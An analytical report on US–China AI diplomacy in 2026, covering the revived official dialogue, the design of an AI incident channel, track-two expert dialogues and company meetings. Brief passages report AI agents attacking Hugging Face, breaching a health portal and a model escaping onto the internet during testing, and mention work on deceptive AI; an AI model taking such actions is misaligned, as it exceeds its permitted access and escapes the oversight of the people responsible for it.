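After Geneva, the two governments held no official AI dialogue for 28 months. That period included the release of DeepSeek's R1, the distillation accusations and Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos. Officials could still ask about these events through embassies and in trade talks, but they had no regular meeting on AI.

In Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to revive the dialogue. The table compares how each side has described that agreement and later ones.

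| Meeting in 2026 | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A "protocol" on AI, particularly to keep models from non-state actors | An intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
| New York, 20 September | A formal mechanism with an emergency line | A first dialogue on AI, within the trade consultations |
| Washington, 23–25 September | A Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for SI incidents | An AI Dialogue, next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for AI incidents |
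| Shenzhen, 19 November | No major military operation without a human involved | Work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |

#### Beijing

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the first to describe the May agreement, on American television. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the dialogue the following Tuesday, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The ministry's spokesman said the two countries should promote the "development and governance" of AI, but the report does not quote him on a protocol or non-state actors.

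Achieving Bessent's aim would burden the two countries' developers unequally. An American company that runs its model on its own servers can decide who uses it. DeepSeek and some other Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them. A serious rule against access by non-state actors would force those companies to change how they do business, which may be one reason Beijing preferred broader language.

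The Chinese researcher Sun Chenghao expected the new talks to cover more than the 2024 talks, and suggested topics such as AI's effect on youth employment. Easy topics can keep a dialogue going, but they also take up the time of the few officials who could work on harder ones.

#### New York

On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters. Bessent called the talks successful, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reports that the two sides discussed a channel for communicating concerns about AI.

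Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry said that China and the United States had held their "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). A fuller Chinese report on the financial site Wallstreetcn, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* ("Commerce Ministry: China and the US Held Their First Dialogue on AI"), adds that He and Bessent led the dialogue.

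Chinese officials had also called Geneva a first meeting. Restarting the count reflects a real change, because trade negotiators now handle the AI talks. He Lifeng and Bessent can reach their presidents quickly, and trade gives them a reason to keep meeting. But a quarrel over tariffs can now interrupt the AI talks, and either man can try to exchange a concession on one subject for one on the other.

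The Commerce Ministry's account did not mention an emergency line. On the same day, a New York Times reporter asked the Foreign Ministry to confirm Bessent's claim that the two sides had agreed on one, according to Beijing Daily's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* ("Have China and the US Agreed on an Emergency AI Hotline?", 2026). Both governments answered publicly within two days by announcing an incident channel at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington.

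#### Washington

The September announcements are the closest the two governments have come to a joint text on AI since the talks resumed. Their wording differs slightly. As ChinaTechNews quotes them, the White House wrote that the countries had "established" the dialogue, while China's State Council wrote that they agreed on its "establishment". One announcement said the next exchange would take place "by November" and the other said "in November", so both put it before December.

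The name used for the technology could matter more. The leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to the Greek site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* ("The US and China Agree on a Communication Channel for AI Incidents", 2026). But the State Council's text uses "AI", as does Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

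Superintelligence (SI) usually means AI far more capable than people in almost every field. An official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing incident could therefore argue that the system involved was not capable enough to count as SI. The matching Chinese text weakens that argument, and a shared definition would rule it out.

#### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, after a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. China's summary of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI and drug control. The United States had not yet published its own summary when The Straits Times published *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

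Bessent, who was at Trump's side when the meeting began, described the understanding on CNBC the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and later that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

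These are different rules. If a general orders an attack with drones that choose their own targets, the attack satisfies the second rule because a human launched it, but it may break the first because software decides whom to kill. The Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An Algorithm Must Not Decide over Life and Death") asks whether approving a whole operation would be enough, or whether a commander would have to confirm every strike. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

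The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a Xinhua report that Xi told Trump the countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". The phrase could refer to weapons, civilian systems that escape their operators' control, or both. Centrum.cz notes that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's summary mentioned no limits on military systems.

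Bessent may have been reporting a more specific private conversation, or he may have read a military promise into a general remark. His record gives some reason to believe him, since he had also been the first to describe the May dialogue and the emergency line, and Beijing confirmed both within days. But Beijing has not publicly confirmed the "protocol" on non-state actors either, so he may tend to describe agreements in more detail than Beijing has accepted.

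Even a written version might change little. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. Without clear limits, he said, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds is "involved" in the decision but adds little judgement of his own.

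### Did the dialogue meet in November?

Bessent had set out plans for the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper group UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The China–US AI Dialogue Takes the Stage") that the next round was set for 27 November and that officials were working on the agenda and the list of participants.

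As of 24 November, the round had not yet taken place. Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed in the Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("The China–US AI Dialogue: What to Discuss Next") that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the dialogue had taken place or reported any results. It may have been delayed, or officials may have met without saying so. The September texts committed the two sides only to an "exchange", which could also describe the presidents' own conversation in Shenzhen.

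The two militaries were more open about their meetings. Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). China had cut off such talks in 2022, but they were growing by late 2026. A general breakdown in relations therefore can't explain the lack of news about the AI dialogue.

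### How an incident alert would work

The US and Chinese governments have agreed that an incident channel should exist but have said little about how it would work. An alert would have to pass through six steps before it could be useful.

| Step | What has to happen | Public position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A developer or a victim notices that an AI system has done something dangerous | Not settled |
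| Report | The developer tells its own government | Not settled |
| Threshold | The government decides whether to notify the other country | "Serious" incidents, without a definition |
| Transmission | Staff send the alert and someone receives it | Channel agreed in principle, staff not named |
| Disclosure | The alert gives enough detail to be useful | Not settled |
| Response | The receiver checks the alert and decides what to do | Not settled |

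The governments may have agreed on more in private. If they haven't, they still have a lot to build, because a weakness at any step can stop the alert. If each of the six steps works 80% of the time, independently of the others, the alert gets through only about 26% of the time. For it to get through 80% of the time, each step would have to work about 96% of the time.

#### Detection and reporting

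Bessent has described the channel only as a way to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving a country's own models, EconoTimes reports. But a government can't warn its rival about an incident that its own companies haven't noticed. OpenAI established only about a week after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face that its own agents had probably carried it out. In such a case, the victim's government may learn of the attack first and would need the channel to ask whether the other country's system is responsible.

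The phrase "its own models" is also hard to apply. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got onto the internet while an American company was testing it. China's government might not have known about the test, and the American government might not have considered the model its responsibility. Requiring the country where the system is running to send the alert would cover most such cases, but it would work less well for an agent that had copied itself onto computers in several countries.

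In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says both countries would first need national rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but usually gives them 15 days, and the reports go to a state office. That may be quick enough to learn from an accident, but not to stop one. A company might also delay a report if it expected its government to pass the details to Beijing, so it would need to know in advance what the alert to Beijing would contain.

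#### The threshold

In earlier talks, the United States and China considered notifying each other of incidents that reached the level of national security, according to the Hungarian outlet Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026). Neither government has said publicly who would decide whether an incident had reached that level.

Experts who spoke to VOA would set different thresholds. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face would clearly meet Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's. An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian health portal would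 meet neither test unless the harm reached the United States or China.

A low threshold could produce so many alerts that staff stop taking them seriously, as could have happened with the KGB's long list of warning signs. With a high threshold, staff might go years without using the line and be out of practice when they needed it. Governments could avoid part of this problem by having technical staff routinely exchange minor notices and reserving calls to senior officials for dangerous cases. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, says an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

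Sisson also distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A channel is much better suited to accidents, because a government has no reason to announce its own deliberate attack. But a government may need the channel after criminals carry out an attack, to show that it was not responsible.

#### Staff and disclosure

Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety bodies or new regulators. This would be easier in the United States, which could use CAISI, than in China, which has no counterpart agency. Good staff and equipment won't help if China chooses not to answer, as in 2023, when it declined an American call on a working military line.

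The most useful alert would say exactly how the system was breaking in, but that could also teach the rival how to do the same. A first message could leave out the model's design and give the following:

- when the incident began and whether it is still going on
- which systems the AI has reached
- the internet addresses and files that would help defenders find it
- what the developer is doing to stop it
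- whom to contact for more information

Sending even this much could be embarrassing, and it might reveal which foreign networks the sender can see into. Triolo says how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

#### What the receiver believes

The receiver still has to decide whether the sender is telling the truth. In a hypothetical case, American officials find an AI system in a power company's network and think an accident and a deliberate Chinese attack are equally likely. Beijing would send an alert within a day of an accident 60% of the time, and would falsely report an accident after 20% of deliberate attacks.

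By Bayes' rule, an alert raises the probability of an accident from 50% to 75%, and the lack of one lowers it to 33%. The channel therefore makes silence more suspicious, even though a government will also be silent if its developer hasn't noticed anything.

Slow detection would remove most of the benefit. If Beijing could send an alert within a day after only 25% of accidents, an alert would raise the probability to just 56% and silence would lower it to 48%, so the Americans would learn almost nothing either way. Better monitoring inside AI companies may therefore improve the channel more than a better line between the capitals would.

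Officials who don't believe an alert could still use the addresses in it to protect their networks, and they could ask for more evidence before retaliating.

### The case against official talks, and the replies

Sceptics suspect that Beijing uses talks on AI safety to seek relief from export controls, and they can cite Geneva as a good example. The new arrangement could make this easier for Beijing, because the officials in charge of the AI dialogue also negotiate trade. After Shenzhen, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told The Straits Times that China had to stop the "spiral" of new American controls and should negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier members of Trump's team.

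So far the talks have not brought China much relief. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department tightened the limits on advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent defended the restrictions the day after the summit. This is evidence against the claim that dialogue leads Washington to make concessions, but not proof, because the limits might have been stricter without the summit.

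Discussing chips in separate meetings would answer part of the objection. Sun told AFP that this could improve the atmosphere, and on the American side MacCarthy and Schonander recommend it too. The two governments have instead given AI and trade to the same negotiators. They could still assign the incident channel to technical staff with no authority over trade, which would make it harder for either side to use the channel as leverage.

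Another objection is that the two governments trust each other too little for serious agreements. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship can support. He pointed out that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. A government that expects to catch up has little reason to accept limits now. Yet McGuire also thinks dialogue can help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence, so he is mainly arguing for modest expectations.

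Chinese reluctance only partly explains the modest results. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails to AI because he wanted to preserve the American lead. At the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. His administration would probably have rejected strict common rules even if Chinese negotiators had offered them.

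Supporters also argue that the talks serve American interests. In July 2026, former US officials argued that AI safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese delegates' questions could show which risks worry them and how much they know about testing, but American delegates would reveal the same things about their own side. And if Americans promote the talks as a way to find China's weaknesses, Chinese officials will have good reason to send diplomats with prepared statements instead of engineers.

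The sceptics' objections are weakest against the incident channel. Neither government wants to retaliate for an accident, so both could benefit from the channel even if they agreed on nothing else. The main remaining doubt is whether Beijing would answer. Before a crisis, each government could easily check whether the other responds by sending regular test messages, as American and Soviet operators did to keep their hotline working.

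## Track-two dialogues on frontier AI

Experts from the two countries kept meeting during the 28 months when their governments held no official dialogue on AI. In September 2026 Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, wrote in ChinaTalk that Concordia AI had counted twelve track-two dialogues between China and the West.

The participants vary by dialogue. The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS mainly involves security scholars and former officials, while the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior computer scientists. Singer convenes meetings between American and Chinese AI experts for the Carnegie Endowment. Carnegie hosted the Singapore dialogue where a Chinese participant asked Anthropic for access to Mythos. CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue also held four dialogues with European experts in 2024 and 2025, according to Tsinghua CISS's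 *Summary and Key Outcomes China–Europe Track II Dialogue* (2026).

The twelve dialogues probably amount to fewer than twelve independent channels. CISS co-hosts at least two of these series. The Berggruen Institute has helped pay for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and lent its house in Venice to IDAIS. If Beijing told CISS to stop meeting foreigners, or one donor lost interest, several channels could be disrupted at once.

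### How a dialogue works

Members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue explained their methods at a public webinar, Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). The dialogue began in July 2019, when people from Brookings approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, at a forum that Tsinghua was hosting. The first round followed in October. By January 2025 the teams had held eleven rounds, meeting in third countries, or online during the pandemic.

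Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) names 17 people on the Chinese team. Most are scholars of international relations or security, and two are retired senior colonels. Only one is listed as the head of a technical laboratory, and none is listed as working for an AI developer. The list also mentions "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Colin Kahl, who led the American team at the time of the webinar, had been under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration. People like him know which officials to call after a dialogue, but they do not train models themselves.

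Organizers must also decide how confidential a dialogue will be. Chris Meserole, who helped to start the dialogue, said that publishing nothing for the first few years took the pressure off the conversation. Many meetings use the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes one such forum. A meeting can be off the record and still publish its conclusions. Experts at the eighth round of another dialogue, held in Beijing in October 2025, issued a joint text and a list of delegates in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

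To get beyond prepared speeches, the Brookings–Tsinghua teams began by exchanging written memos. Meserole thought the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. If Americans believe that the Chinese military doesn't know how unreliable these systems are, they may expect it to deploy them early and feel they have to do the same. A Chinese memo that lists the failures weakens this case for early deployment. Meserole is a founder of the project he is describing, and the memos could reassure only the people who read them, but his account identifies a specific mistake that contact might correct.

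The teams also compiled a glossary. By February 2023 the Chinese side had proposed 64 terms and the American side 42, and they had jointly interpreted 25. They set the two governments' published definitions side by side rather than trying to negotiate a single definition of each term. Definitions matter because they determine what a government's promises cover. A government that counts a weapon as autonomous only if nobody can stop it after launch could promise never to use autonomous weapons and still deploy many that the other government would call autonomous. Xiao Qian of CISS said that the teams took encouragement from the joint nuclear glossary that the five recognised nuclear powers published in 2022 after ten years of work.

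Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote war games for the dialogue. In one type of scenario, an AI-enabled weapon causes an accident, and she made sure nobody could tell which country the weapon belonged to. When the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same side. The two teams took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found that each team's choices showed what it feared most.

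Finally, the results of a track-two dialogue have to reach officials. David Edelman, an American participant who used to work in government, explained in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that officials rarely have time for "100-hour dialogues, 50-page studies". They can take an idea from a track-two meeting or ignore it, with "total deniability" either way. That deniability also makes it hard to trace where an official got an idea.

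### What the security experts heard about AGI

The webinar also shows some of what American participants could learn about Chinese views. Ryan Hass of Brookings said his Chinese colleagues seemed more sceptical about artificial general intelligence (AGI) than the Americans. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar, said he personally doubted that current methods would lead to it. Dong Ting of CISS thought many Chinese start-ups concentrated on applications because their investors wanted quick returns. Xiao added that some Chinese scientists strongly believed AGI was coming, and that the debate in China was fierce.

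An American listener would have had some reason to doubt that China was hiding a crash programme. But the webinar took place on 10 January 2025, ten days before DeepSeek surprised Washington by releasing R1. Dong's explanation may have been right about most Chinese start-ups, but it fits DeepSeek poorly because DeepSeek had a hedge fund behind it. Security scholars can explain how people in Beijing think about AI, but they have no special knowledge of what a private laboratory is building.

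### The scientists' statements

IDAIS draws on people who know the technology better. It first met in 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* names the four conveners as Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The participants told governments and developers that "coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance is critical" to preventing unacceptable risks to humanity.

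The group met twice in 2024, in Beijing and then in Venice. Yao signed the statements from all three meetings, and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, signed the last two, according to FAR.AI's page on the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Guest and Williams report that some people from companies signed the Beijing statement. They consider this notable because they know of few leaders of Chinese AI companies who have warned of catastrophic risks. The Venice statement, quoted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, says that rapid progress is "pushing humanity closer to a world where AI meets and surpasses human intelligence" and that experts expect such systems within decades.

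The scientists met again in Shanghai in July 2025 to discuss AI systems that deceive people. The Safe AI Forum hosted the meeting with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. Hinton and more than 20 other experts signed the resulting "Shanghai Consensus". The first of its three proposals would require frontier models to pass safety evaluations, some by third parties, before deployment, according to an article on the Chinese site NetEase.

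These statements are good evidence that prominent scientists in both countries share a concern about losing control of AI, but much weaker evidence of the Chinese government's views. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after an AI conference in Shanghai that July, found regulators still mainly concerned with information security and politically sensitive content. It expected little support for proposals about loss of control, and more for proposals about criminals and terrorists. TC260's framework discussed loss of control at length two months later, but it is voluntary, so the scientists may have influenced what regulators write more than what they enforce.

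China's network of AI safety institutes, CnAISDA, may be an example of transfer inside China. Its leading figures include Yao, Fu Ying and Xue Lan, who advises China's State Council. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), they worked towards it for years while taking part in international discussions of frontier risks and responding to priorities at home. Because the same people were involved in both, the dialogues probably had some influence on CnAISDA. But Carnegie traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, several years before IDAIS existed. Foreign colleagues may have given CnAISDA's leaders better arguments and more standing in Beijing without having persuaded them that the problem was real.

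### Did track two prepare the Geneva talks?

Supporters of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue often say that it helped to prepare the official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. A few weeks before Geneva, Hass and Kahl described only the teams' aim, writing in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that they had worked discreetly "in part to help lay a path" for the governments to deal with each other directly. In May 2026, MacCarthy and Schonander claimed a result, writing in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that the dialogues had "helped lay the groundwork" for Geneva, but they gave no evidence for this.

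The claim could mean that the dialogue made the governments more willing to talk, that it helped them agree on an agenda, or that it supplied something they later agreed on.

The teams' discussions plausibly made the two governments more willing to hold official talks. The teams had discussed military AI for four years before Biden and Xi approved those talks, so officials had some reason to think the subject could be discussed civilly. However, other factors could also have contributed. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) describes months of preparation by representatives of the two countries before the presidents met in November 2023. AI had also become a major political subject that year, and other groups were active. DefenseScoop (2024) reported on a separate track-two dialogue between American and Chinese AI experts, held in Thailand in the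 same month as the Geneva talks.

The evidence on the agenda suggests the opposite. Hass himself called the Biden administration's attempt at talks "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", and said the two sides arrived with different expectations about the topics. A well-connected track-two dialogue should have been able to warn both governments of this mismatch. It may have done so and been ignored, but in that case its insights still failed to shape the official talks.

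The list of delegates raises a further doubt about whether the track-two agenda carried over into the official talks. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is about AI in national security, and Hass and Kahl wanted the official talks to cover military uses. But the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) mentions no defence officials from either country. It lists American officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, and Chinese officials from the Foreign Ministry, the party's foreign affairs office, and several technology and planning bodies. MacCarthy and Schonander nevertheless describe the Geneva meeting as focused on military applications, which fits the idea of a carried-over agenda better than it fits this list. The list also complicates Singer's account of a Chinese delegation made up of foreign-policy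 experts, since the industry ministry and the internet regulator both sent people.

The Lima statement of November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons is the best candidate for official policy that the dialogue influenced. The teams had agreed on that principle by the spring. Kahl said at the webinar that he was proud the presidents had endorsed it, but did not claim that they got it from the dialogue. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the dialogue, said the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary". But the glossary came out in August 2024, after the teams had agreed on the principle and after the Geneva talks. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article of May 2026, credits the Geneva talks instead.

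By then the teams had also agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, and that people should oversee such weapons. In 2024 the presidents took up only the nuclear principle, which both governments already favoured. If Bessent's account of the Shenzhen summit is right, some form of human involvement in other military decisions followed two years later. This suggests that the governments' existing positions decided which ideas succeeded. The dialogue could still have helped by letting each government learn, without risking the embarrassment of an official refusal, that the other would accept the nuclear principle.

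### What would count as proof

The timing alone can't settle whether the dialogue influenced the decision to hold official talks. Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it did. Suppose also that the governments would have agreed to talk 90% of the time with that influence and 70% of the time without it. By Bayes' rule, their agreement raises the probability of influence to only 56%.

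A government memo that named the dialogue as a reason for holding talks would be much better evidence. If researchers would find such a memo 30% of the time when the dialogue had mattered and 3% of the time when it had not, finding one would raise the probability that it mattered from 50% to 91%. But governments keep most of these files closed, so researchers usually wouldn't find such a memo even if the dialogue had mattered, and failing to find one would lower the probability only to 42%.

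Other evidence of influence could be found without access to secret files. An unusual phrase or proposal might appear in a track-two text first and in an official document later. In May 2026, for example, Xiao Qian called for ways to communicate about AI incidents, and the governments agreed on an incident channel in September. But many other people had proposed one, so the sequence is weak evidence of her influence. A detail in the agreement that only her group had suggested, such as a particular form of alert, would be stronger evidence. Officials with no connection to the organisers might also say where they got an idea.

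Researchers also have to account for the state of relations between governments. Xiao said at the webinar that new sanctions made the dialogue harder. When relations improve, experts meet more easily and governments sign more agreements, so meetings and agreements would increase together even if the experts had no influence.

The choice of participants causes a similar problem. People who join a track-two dialogue usually think talking is worthwhile, and those who find it pointless tend to leave. Participants' reports of growing trust may partly reflect who stayed. Organisers could reduce this problem by recording what participants believe before their first meeting and following up with those who drop out. For now they rely on weaker evidence. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) based the advice to organisers in *International AI safety dialogues* on comparable past events, writing about track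 two, and their own experience.

### Talking through a freeze

Supporters of track two say one advantage is that it continues when official contact stops. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has done so at least twice. Its teams worked on their glossary while China was refusing senior military talks. CISS dates its count of proposed terms to February 2023, the month of the unanswered call about the balloon, and Dong joined the glossary group that September. The dialogue also continued after May 2024, when the official AI talks lapsed.

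Xiao and Zhu, in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, write that discussions between 2019 and 2024 "progressed haltingly" because of strategic tensions. Meserole thought the group got through the pandemic largely because its members had already met in person and had dinner together. A new group formed during a freeze would not have had that advantage. Xiao wrote in September 2026 that Chinese and American researchers had increasingly limited opportunities to engage directly, despite the number of dialogues.

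A surviving dialogue also can't replace an official channel. Nothing suggests that experts comparing definitions in February 2023 could have persuaded the Chinese military to answer the phone. The experts did preserve some relationships and a partly shared vocabulary, which save time when officials want to talk again, but the poor preparation for Geneva shows that officials don't always use them.

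### Whether participants speak freely

Critics doubt that Chinese participants can say what they think, and the webinar gives some support to both sides of that argument. Chinese experts gave noticeably different answers from one another about AGI in front of an audience. But when a journalist asked how the two countries differed on military AI, nobody replied at first. Schneider then said that no one present could speak for either country's military, and that the United States had published policies on military AI while the group was still waiting for similar statements from China. Chinese participants may be franker in private, but the contrast suggests that their freedom to speak depends on the topic.

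Chinese participants may also report to intelligence services. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens, and it isn't reassuring that some members of the Chinese team are unnamed. But reporting home is part of the purpose of track two. American participants brief their own officials, and Chinese scholars could not influence their government if their notes never reached it. Americans shouldn't say anything at these meetings that they wouldn't want Chinese intelligence to read, whoever is in the room.

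A participant who speaks on government instructions can still be informative. The request in Singapore, if Beijing approved it, showed how much the Chinese government wanted access to Mythos. A scholar's assurance that China's intentions are peaceful deserves much less weight, because the scholar could give it just as easily if it were false.

Candour can be risky for participants. Xiao wants venues where experts can disagree without creating political or regulatory trouble for themselves or their employers, or making it harder for themselves to travel afterwards. Many of the American experts in Cerny and Truex's study had related worries. Confidentiality therefore protects participants from their own governments and colleagues as well as from the other side, which is a good reason to accept some of the difficulty it causes researchers.

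### Agreement among people who already agree

Another objection is that track-two dialogues mostly bring together people who would have agreed anyway. Kimmel offers a little evidence on this. He asked seven former American officials with experience of talks with China, and six people involved in track two or AI safety, to rate twelve topics for an official dialogue. Both groups broadly thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic.

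A sample of thirteen people from one man's professional network can't establish much, and the difference has several possible causes. Optimists may be more likely to join track-two dialogues. Participants may also have learned from the meetings that Chinese experts are more flexible than former officials suppose. Or private talks may make agreement look easier than it is, because nobody in the room has to defend a concession to a legislature or a general.

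Participants' best reply is that agreement was never the only aim. The glossary recorded differences, and the scenarios showed that the two teams worried about different dangers. An official preparing for talks may learn more from a clear account of a disagreement than from a joint statement of what participants already agreed on. This reply is weaker for IDAIS, which mainly produces joint statements by scientists who were already alarmed. Those statements are more useful for showing governments that the concern is shared than as evidence that dialogue changes minds.

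### What experts can safely discuss

The remaining objection is that American experts may give away useful technical knowledge. According to Guest and Williams, a participant could reveal how advanced a country's models are deliberately, believing that openness builds trust, or by accident, for example while discussing which research her company is investing in. Dinners and friendships make participants more candid, as Meserole says, but they also make deliberate disclosure more likely.

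People can discuss the topics that Guest and Williams consider fairly safe, such as risk assessments and outside audits, without private technical detail. Some of these practices would make proliferation less likely if Chinese developers adopted them, because a laboratory well protected against espionage is also harder for terrorists or criminals to steal from. The same goes for rules about what researchers should publish, and for ways to share the benefits of AI with other countries without spreading its dangers.

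Some technical work also seems fairly safe. Guest and Williams suggest methods that do little to make a model more capable:

- detecting when an AI system is behaving in an unusual and possibly dangerous way
- keeping AI systems safe when they interact with one another
- discouraging systems from seeking excessive influence

They would also share technical details of tests for abilities that could help a model escape human oversight. Tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons are more sensitive, since a good test may itself contain dangerous knowledge. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* assigns evaluations of dangerous capabilities to official talks and recommends new approaches to safety as one topic for track two.

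It isn't always clear in advance which research is harmless. Guest and Williams mention that interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, seems to have helped developers build models that can handle longer texts. Researchers had pursued it partly for safety reasons. Their analysis doesn't cover espionage against attendees, such as an attempt to copy data from a delegate's laptop, which no choice of agenda would prevent.

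The risk of a leak depends heavily on who attends. Most of the named Chinese members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue don't know how a frontier model was trained, so they could not reveal it, and the same is probably true of many of their American counterparts. Engineers from AI developers could correct more misunderstandings about what each country's laboratories are doing, but they also know far more that could leak.

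## AI companies as a channel between rival states

Most of the engineers missing from track-two dialogues work for AI companies. Since 2023, a few of these companies have held their own meetings with people from the rival country, and their chief executives have begun to address governments directly. The companies know much more than diplomats about how frontier models behave, but they have products to sell and no authority to speak for a state.

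### Meetings with Chinese experts

In July and October 2023, scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met Chinese AI experts in Geneva. The Financial Times revealed the meetings in January 2024. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*, the Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and state-backed institutions, and ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu took no part. The headline Il Sole 24 Ore gave the story, *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, is therefore misleading.

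The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works mostly on the Middle East and North Africa, convened the meetings. Its founder, Salman Shaikh, said the main aim was to highlight the "vulnerabilities, risks and opportunities" of AI models used worldwide. One participant expected later meetings to favour technical proposals for fitting AI to each society's legal and cultural standards, according to The Virginia Star's *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (2024). Phrasing the goal that way lets the two sides discuss methods without first agreeing on values.

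American government testers began checking Anthropic's models for nuclear risks only in April 2024, so in 2023 company staff could probably speak with more authority than most officials about how frontier models fail. The exchange was lopsided, however, because professors at Tsinghua could explain Chinese policy and research but knew little about what private Chinese laboratories were building. One of those laboratories, DeepSeek, surprised Washington fifteen months after the second meeting.

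DailyAI reports a claim that the meetings helped later dialogues. The timing is consistent with this, since the second meeting took place a month before Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks. But governments knew about the meetings, which were secret only from the public, and may also have been planning talks of their own.

In October 2026, a delegation from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety group, visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters to brief technical staff and others on China's approach to AI safety, according to a Politico report relayed in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026). The delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington. Google DeepMind has joined discussions that Concordia hosted.

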